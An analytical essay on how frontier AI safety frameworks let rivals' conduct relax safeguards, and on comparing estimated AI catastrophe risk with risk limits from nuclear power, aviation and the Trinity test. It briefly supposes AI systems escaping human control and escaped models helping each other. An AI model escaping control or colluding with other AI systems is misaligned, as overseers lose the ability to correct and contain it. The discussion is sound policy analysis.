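Since version 2 (April 2025), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has included a section on marginal risk. If a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for those capabilities. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share evidence that they are stronger.

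OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It was still applying the framework on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that Astra had become the company's first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, makes comparison with rivals a routine part of assessment rather than an exception. When Google judges its safeguards against misuse, it may consider what other public models can do and how well they are safeguarded. Google reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if similar models have few safeguards. The framework does not list this consideration for safeguards against misalignment or automated AI research. For every type of risk,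 however, Google may treat security against theft as adequate if it matches that of similar models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked down the previous version for letting comparisons with competitors justify deployment.

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, went furthest by classing a model as critical only if a specified disaster would not happen without that particular model. Under this but-for test, two equally dangerous models from different companies could each escape the label because the other existed. Meta replaced that framework in April 2026 with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new framework as a "significantly updated and more rigorous version", so the 2025 wording should not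 be read as current policy.

| Company and version | What a rival's conduct can justify | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 (July 2026) | Going ahead although industry-wide risk is high | Extra disclosure; approval by board and trust if the argument plays a major role |
| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025) | Lower safeguards in one area | Confirmed facts, no meaningful rise in overall risk, a public announcement, and stronger safeguards than the rival's |
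| Google, 3.1 (April 2026) | Accepting the remaining misuse risk, or a level of security | A case-by-case judgement; security may simply match that of similar models |
| Meta, first version (February 2025, since replaced) | Not classing a model as critical | The disaster could happen without this model |

OpenAI has the strictest written test for lowering safeguards, but the test may be very hard to apply. Williams and colleagues point out that companies struggle to measure the capabilities of their own models, let alone a competitor's, and that outsiders may not be able to see some of a rival's safeguards.

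Lowering safeguards also leaves the total risk unchanged only if people who want to do harm would already have used the model with the weakest safeguards. Suppose four companies each face 100 attempts at misuse a year. Three block 99% of attempts and the fourth blocks 50%, so 53 attempts succeed. If the first three then lower their safeguards to block 51%, just above the fourth, 197 succeed. If all 400 attempts had been made on the fourth company's model, 200 would succeed both before and after the change.

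Real attackers probably fall somewhere in between. Some won't know which model is weakest, some will find it hard to use, and some will do best by combining two models. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, don't involve attackers switching between models, and the harm grows with the number of people exposed. Williams and colleagues think the switching argument applies even less to loss of control. If one unsafe model carries a 1% chance of it, a second could double the risk, at least if the two risks are independent, and several escaped models might help each other.

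### When every developer makes the same argument

The best defence of these policies is that AI safety is a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. Anthropic argues that if it paused while less careful companies kept developing AI, those companies would set the pace of development and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

Suppose a careful and a careless developer are equally likely to be the first to build a superintelligence. The chance of catastrophe is 5% if the careful one is first and 15% if the careless one is, so the overall risk is 10%. If the careful developer pauses alone, the risk rises to 15%. If both wait until they have better safeguards, it might fall to 1%. The careful developer is therefore right not to pause alone, even though a pause that both agreed to could be much safer.

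The defence is weaker when every developer uses it. Both companies in the example may believe they are the more careful one, but at least one must be wrong. Because both make the same argument, outsiders cannot use it to decide which company to believe. A developer that claims to be safer than its rivals therefore needs to provide evidence that outsiders can check.

Every developer can truthfully make the argument from overdetermination at the same time. If five companies' deployments carry a 10% risk of the same catastrophe, and any one of them would be enough to cause it, each company is right that withdrawing alone would not reduce the risk. But if all five withdrew, the risk would fall to zero. A regulator who assessed each company only by the risk it adds to the other four would approve all five.

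*marginal risk is bs* objects that "everyone else is doing it" is rarely an excuse for endangering lives. Its example is a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, which learns that another laboratory is just as careless. The first laboratory clearly must not carry on, but this doesn't count against marginal risk as such. If the two risks are independent, the first laboratory still adds 0.99 percentage points to the monthly chance of a pandemic, so its marginal risk, correctly calculated, is also too high. Careless rivals substantially reduce a developer's marginal risk only when they would probably cause the same harm anyway.

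How hard the problem is to escape depends on what the companies want. In a prisoner's dilemma, each prefers to go ahead whatever the others do, so somebody has to change the incentives. Trust may be enough in a stag hunt, where each prefers to hold back as long as the others do. The post's author suggests, in a reply to a commenter, that a race with a very high risk of extinction is a stag hunt, because no developer would want to take that risk even without rivals. That seems right only if the companies agree about the risk, since one that puts it at 0.1% might go ahead even if the others held back.

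Anthropic's policy includes promises suited to a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is each player's best choice only if the others cooperate too. For models that could largely automate AI research, Anthropic will delay development if necessary to match its competitors' precautions, but only if it has strong evidence that all of them can show that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has a clear lead. Such promises help only if some company takes precautions first, because if every company waits for strong evidence about all the others, none of them has to slow down.

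Companies can sometimes slow down on their own. In August 2026 OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. But a short pause sets a leading company back only a little, and Anthropic's argument is about pauses long enough to lose the lead.

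Anthropic says its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must justify their systems' safety and whether their arguments were good enough. GovAI agrees that the collective action problem is real, and therefore thinks Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

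## The argument that AI exceeds other industries' risk limits

A developer that measures itself against its rivals takes its standard from inside the AI industry. Many critics take theirs from aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors instead, and conclude that AI developers run risks that regulators would never permit elsewhere. Set out in steps, their argument is:

1. Informed people give an AI catastrophe a substantial probability, often 10% or more.
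2. Regulators make other industries keep the risk of far smaller disasters below about 1 in a million a year.
3. It makes sense to compare these two quantities.
4. A limit on the risk of extinction should be at least as strict as a limit on the risk of a smaller disaster.
5. AI development is therefore far beyond tolerable risk.

### Russell, Tegmark and a reliability engineer

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, often makes this argument. Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, quotes him as reasoning that if a 1 in 10 million annual chance of a nuclear meltdown is acceptable, the limit for extinction has to be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Russell concluded that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. Those multiples imply a risk of only 0.1%. Whitworth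 lists estimates from company leaders of 10% to 25%, which would make AI at least 10 million times too dangerous by Russell's standard.

Russell used different numbers in New Delhi two months later. According to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), he said that European reactors must keep their risk of failure below 1 in 10 million a year, that engineers at AI companies had privately given him odds of extinction of 60% or 70%, and that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". A risk 50 million times the reactor limit would be 500%. The multiple makes sense only against his stricter limit of 1 in 100 million for extinction, where it gives a risk of 10% to 50%. The odds he reported also had no end date, so he was comparing a total probability with an annual one.

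Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. The institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) gives the American limit on nuclear meltdowns as 1 in a million per year. Later that year, in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Shapira, Tegmark gave the limit as 1 in 10,000 per year, a hundred times looser.

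*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) lists safety standards from many industries, and the list helps explain the disagreement. The limit for an American reactor is 1 in 10,000 a year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large release of radioactive material. The French and Russian limit for a large release is 1 in 10 million. Tegmark's looser figure therefore fits the American standard for core damage, and Russell's fits the French standard for a large release.

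Joe Rogero assessed industrial risks at ExxonMobil before he joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), he places AI on a risk matrix, a chart that engineers use to sort dangers by likelihood and severity. A well-run American refinery routinely accepts, very roughly, at most a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of one death from any one source. For AI, he uses a survey median of 5% to 10% for the chance of human extinction, a risk too large to fit on the original chart. He writes that a risk like this would have stopped operations at once in his old job.

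Rogero is more careful than Russell about what he is comparing. He concedes that his figure is the total risk from a whole field, while a risk matrix normally shows one project's risk in one year. He also concedes that he has left out the benefits of AI. He thinks his conclusion would hold even if these corrections lowered the risk by a few orders of magnitude.

### How high the forecast has to be

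A limit of 1 in a million a year allows a total risk of about 1 in 100,000 over ten years. Anyone who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years higher than that thinks AI exceeds the limit, so the argument doesn't depend on the probability being 10%.

Most published forecasts by sceptics are well above this level. The median superforecaster in 2022 gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which is about 50 in a million a year if spread evenly. The sceptics whom the Forecasting Research Institute recruited in 2023 put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, or about 16 in a million a year. A critic who rejects the argument because the forecasts are too high therefore has to defend a figure far below these sceptics' estimates.

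She could instead argue, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that nobody can tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in a million. If that is true, it is a good reason to doubt estimates of how far AI exceeds the limit, but it also means that nobody can show that AI meets the limit.

### Totals, years and single plants

How far AI exceeds the limit depends on which limit a critic chooses and how she divides the forecast. The table starts from a 10% personal probability of catastrophe over ten years.

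| How the 10% is divided | Limit | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| Not divided | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 million times |
| Evenly over ten years | 1 in 10 million a year | About 100,000 times |
| Evenly over ten years | 1 in a million a year | About 10,000 times |
| Evenly over ten years | 1 in 10,000 a year | About 100 times |
| Evenly over 500 deployments | 1 in a million per deployment | About 200 times |

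Comparing the figures without dividing is a mistake because they cover different periods. For example, Zamalloa-Chion lists an American target of about 1 in 4,300 for the chance that a bridge fails during a 75-year service life, which is about 1 in 320,000 a year. Comparing the lifetime figure with an annual limit would overstate the risk by a factor of 75 and make bridges look dangerous.

The other comparisons in the table use matching periods or units, but they still measure a whole industry against one plant or one product. A reactor limit, for example, applies to each reactor. If the world had 400 reactors and each had a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of core damage, the chance of at least one such accident would be about 4% a year. That is higher than the 1.05% a year implied by a ten-year forecast of 10% for AI.

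Core damage at one reactor doesn't kill everyone, so this forecast doesn't imply that nuclear power is more dangerous than AI. But when whole industries are compared, the case against AI depends mainly on extinction being much worse than core damage, and much less on it being more likely.

Russell adjusts only modestly for severity, making the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown. If a meltdown would kill 1,000 people, extinction would kill about 8 million times as many. Keeping expected deaths equal would then mean tightening a limit of 1 in 10 million to 1 in 80 trillion. A regulator who considered only the risk to each individual would not tighten the limit, but would have no reason to loosen it either, unless AI offered benefits that a reactor doesn't.

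If the 10% forecast is even roughly right, the risk from the AI industry as a whole is far above any limit that a regulator has set for a comparable or smaller harm to the public. Even a hundredth of that risk would be about 100 times higher than 1 in a million a year.

### From the industry to one release

A high total probability of catastrophe does not show that any particular release breaks a limit. If the whole 10% comes from 500 deployments, at least one of them must carry a risk of 2.1 in 10,000 or more, far above a limit of 1 in a million. But that deployment could be a system nobody has designed yet, and the other 499 could comply.

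A regulator who accepted the forecast would have a strong reason to inspect every powerful system before release, but she would need evidence about a particular model to conclude that it was too dangerous.

Russell wants developers to show, before deploying an AI system, that the risk of losing control of it is below a defined threshold, according to Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*. In NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he says governments should set the acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. In September 2026 he called for "non-negotiable preconditions" for releasing an AI system, like those for aeroplanes and medicines, according to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*.

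A developer could fail Russell's test without having built a dangerous model, just as an aircraft maker that has done no failure analysis gets no certificate even if its aircraft is safe. The proposal doesn't require anyone to prove that a release is too dangerous.

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer, two of them MIRI researchers, argue that AI developers would not meet other industries' risk standards. They reviewed the safety policies that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had in force in early 2025 or had recently published. None stated how much residual risk (the risk left after safeguards) the company would accept, or described a process for estimating probabilities. The companies listed dangers they could foresee and prepared for each, but did not estimate the total risk.

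The reviewers also object that the policies tended to treat test scores as an upper bound on what a model can do, when they are only a lower bound. A test can show that a model has an ability, but failing to find an ability doesn't show that the model lacks it, because users may later find better ways to draw it out. Anthropic's policy promised a convincing case that no unexamined threat posed substantial risk, but it left out highly persuasive AI because the company did not understand that danger well enough, which gives little reason to think the danger is small.

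Collman and colleagues would accept a rough number. A company could say there is a 5% chance of catastrophe in ways it hasn't thought of, and outsiders could then dispute the figure. The policies have changed since, but Anthropic's ratings are in words, so readers still can't use them to tell whether a model meets a numerical limit.

The Future of Life Institute would require stricter proof from companies as their systems become more capable. It classes systems by how many of three properties they have to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. If a system had two, the company would have to show that the risk of major harm was below a level set by national authorities. If it had all three, a probability would not be enough, and the company would have to prove mathematically that people could control the system. The institute doesn't propose a number for the limit.

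Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, disputed the comparison with aircraft in his debate with Tegmark. He said aviation regulators check turbines and other parts against technical standards developed through long experience, rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that a plane won't crash. A general-purpose model has no such list of parts, he argued, and a regulator with power over everything it might do could end up protecting established businesses from competition. Tegmark replied that a law could name the outcomes society won't accept, such as help with biological weapons, and require companies to show that their systems won't cause them. Such a law would not need to define superintelligence.

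Ball objects that a regulator might not apply the limit well. His objection doesn't show that the risk is tolerable, and he accepted that lawsuits after the event can't deal with disasters that cost more than a company owns. Zamalloa-Chion, who shares Tegmark's worry about extinction, similarly fears that a numerical rule would lead companies to produce "fake low probabilities". He wants extreme caution more than exact estimates.

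### Jones on growth and extinction

Regulators can set strict risk limits for nuclear reactors partly because other power stations can supply electricity. Superintelligence might bring benefits that nothing else could, in which case a limit copied from nuclear power could be too strict.

In a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, as Bostrom summarises it, a planner who wants to maximise human well-being decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

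A stripped-down version shows why. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and has a 1% annual risk of killing everyone, and people today value a year of life at six times what they consume in it. To keep the sum short, suppose also that the planner looks only at how well people live once she stops. Running the AI a little longer is worthwhile as long as

growth rate > annual risk × value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption

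The right-hand side starts at 1% × 6, or 6%, so she begins. As people get richer, each has more to lose by dying and less to gain from another rise in income. She stops when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

| If consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth | She stops after | Consumption by then | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
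| A quarter as much | 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |

Both answers allow far more risk than any industrial limit would, and they differ only in the assumed value of money to rich people. On either assumption, she would never start if the annual risk were above about 1.7%.

Bostrom reports that the tolerable risk rises greatly if AI also makes people live longer. That makes sense, since extra years of healthy life don't lose their value as quickly as extra income does. But the model's constant annual risk fits badly with the idea that most of the danger lies in one transition. If the first month of superintelligence carries most of the risk, a planner can't limit it by stopping after four years. A later paper by Houlden adds growth without AI and safety research during a pause, both of which give the planner a reason to wait.

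### Bostrom's 97%

Bostrom's calculation concerns years of life for people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if it succeeds and keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, a launch raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which gives x < 97%

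The figure depends on the large gain in lifespan. If success gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the break-even risk would be 33%. Discounting future years also lowers the break-even risk, to about 44% with 1,400 years at stake and a discount rate of 3% a year.

The 97% also comes from comparing a launch today with no launch ever, a choice that few people propose. Russell wants developers to wait until they can show that a system is safe, so the deaths to count are those that happen during the wait. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent all of them, a year's delay would save lives on balance among existing people only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

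Suppose the risk starts at 10% and safety research halves it every year. Waiting is worthwhile for three years, by which time the risk is 1.25%. A fourth year would remove only about 0.6 percentage points, too little to justify the delay. A regulator who insisted on a risk of 1 in a million would have to wait almost 17 years, during which about a billion people would die of other causes. This is the best argument against borrowing a limit from another industry, but it assumes that superintelligence would abolish nearly all death soon after it arrives. If superintelligence prevented only a tenth of those deaths, waiting would be worthwhile for about three more years.

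In Bostrom's fuller models, the best delay is usually a few years at most, but it is longer if the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk.

These models leave out people who haven't been born. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced existential risk and future generations counted. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds it alarming that he has now set those generations aside. Replying to a critic, Bostrom said he wouldn't endorse the narrower view, all things considered, but thought it could be part of a better one.

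Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom counts years of life instead of asking people what they want. He expects that most people would be appalled by an offer of a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in 2030. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Russell makes the same objection to those who want to hurry, asking who gave them the right to risk human extinction without people's consent.

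Existing limits support the view that consent matters. MIRI reports that NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission. The actual failure rate of crewed launches is nearer 1%. Astronauts know the danger and volunteer for it, while regulators set a much stricter limit for people living near a launch site, who haven't volunteered. A 10% chance of AI catastrophe over ten years would expose everyone on Earth to about the same risk each year as an astronaut takes on one flight.

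Regulators, however, don't ask each neighbour for permission, because they keep the risk low enough that asking seems unnecessary. A risk of 1% a year would be too high for that. A worldwide vote would be fairer than a company's decision, but the majority would still be risking the lives of those who voted no. A vote to wait would also harm some people, including those too ill to live until the launch.

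### Limits for a single experiment

No aircraft or reactor threatens everyone, so the closest precedents are experiments that some scientists feared could destroy the world. In 1942, physicists on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic bomb could start a nuclear reaction that would burn the whole atmosphere. According to MIRI, Arthur Compton, one of the project's scientists, decided to leave if the probability turned out to exceed 3 in a million, preferring the risk of a Nazi bomb to going ahead at those odds.

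The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) gives a different account, in which Compton told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he had approved the test after calculating odds "slightly less" than one in three million. That is about a ninth of MIRI's figure of 3 in a million, which is a limit rather than an estimate of the risk.

The physicists may never have put a probability on igniting the atmosphere. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* says that Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the atmosphere would lose energy faster than the reaction could release it, so the fire could not spread. *Don’t Worry* dates the Los Alamos report on this question to April 1946, nine months after the Trinity test. Compton's number is therefore weak evidence of what risk the project's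 scientists would have tolerated.

Compton's limit of 3 in a million applied to one experiment, so it is still a better match for a release decision than an annual limit for a reactor. MIRI compares it with a 5% risk for the whole field, which is about 17,000 times higher. If a 10% total risk were divided equally among 500 deployments, each share would be about 70 times the limit. Rogero guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would lower the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that massive investment in alignment research would lower it by another factor of 10. A thousandfold reduction, the upper end of these guesses combined, would still leave his 5% at about 17 times Compton's limit.

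Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the probability that people lose control of a superintelligence, which he calls the Compton constant. He and three students put it at 90%. This estimate assumes that someone has built a superintelligence, so it is closer to the risk of one deployment than a forecast for the world is. But there is no theory of how a superintelligence would behave that is comparable to the physics Bethe's group used to calculate how fast air loses heat.

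Even a good physics argument can be wrong. If the argument that the test would not ignite the atmosphere had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, the test would have met a limit of 3 in a million only if the chance of disaster, given an unsound argument, was below 0.3%. Some doubt was reasonable, since American bomb designers later badly underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo.

The physicist Adrian Kent objected to safety arguments for particle colliders in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004). Some people had feared that a collider might produce an exotic form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists used astronomical evidence to put the risk below 2 in 100 million, and considered that reassuring. Kent pointed out that with 6 billion people alive, this bound still allows an expected 120 deaths. He argued that to be consistent with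 existing radiation policy, the risk would have to be no more than about 1 in a million billion a year, even without counting future generations.

Kent's reasoning strongly supports the premise that extinction needs a stricter limit, but it is very hard to apply because no safety argument is reliable enough to establish a probability as low as it requires. The physicists who defended the colliders relied mainly on theoretical reasons to think the disaster impossible. A collider's benefits are also modest compared with those that Jones and Bostrom consider, so a limit that suits colliders might not suit AI.

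Homeland Security Newswire draws the opposite lesson from Trinity. It argues that the prospect of extinction distorts risk calculations, since almost any sacrifice seems justified to avoid it, and that people who warn of AI disasters should provide extraordinary evidence. It is right that the severity of extinction doesn't make it more likely. But the Trinity physicists investigated until they were satisfied that the atmosphere wouldn't burn, without first requiring evidence that it would. That precedent puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to run the experiment.

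### From low ratings to low forecasts

Some sceptics instead argue that forecasts of doom are wrong because present systems are safe. An essay in Breakthrough Journal finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards. It says that every prominent incident involved models that developers were deliberately pushing to their limits, as test pilots do with a prototype, and that alarmists have extrapolated far beyond those conditions.

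The good behaviour of present models is some evidence against a high forecast, but how much depends on what the forecaster expected. Suppose she gives a catastrophe within ten years a 10% chance, and thinks today's models would look safe with 99% probability if no catastrophe is coming and 90% if one is. Seeing that they look safe should lower her forecast only to about 9.2%. If she had instead expected clear warning signs with 50% probability before a catastrophe, her forecast should fall to about 5.3%.

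Hubinger's forecast would hardly change, because he already believed that present models posed a low risk when he made it. The essay's evidence also leaves out models that companies use only internally. The essay argues more directly against the forecasts when it calls the proposed routes to extinction far-fetched. A nuclear war, for instance, could kill hundreds of millions of people, but there are too few working warheads to kill everyone. This argument would be just as strong if today's models were rated "high".

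A low rating contradicts a high forecast when both cover the same systems, harm and period. Someone who thought the models in use in July 2026 had a 10% chance of killing everyone would disagree with Anthropic. Low risks for every future system would also rule out a high total. If developers made 500 deployments in ten years and each had an actual risk of 1 in a million, a forecast of 10% would be about 200 times too high. But most of those systems don't exist yet, so nobody has been able to assess them.
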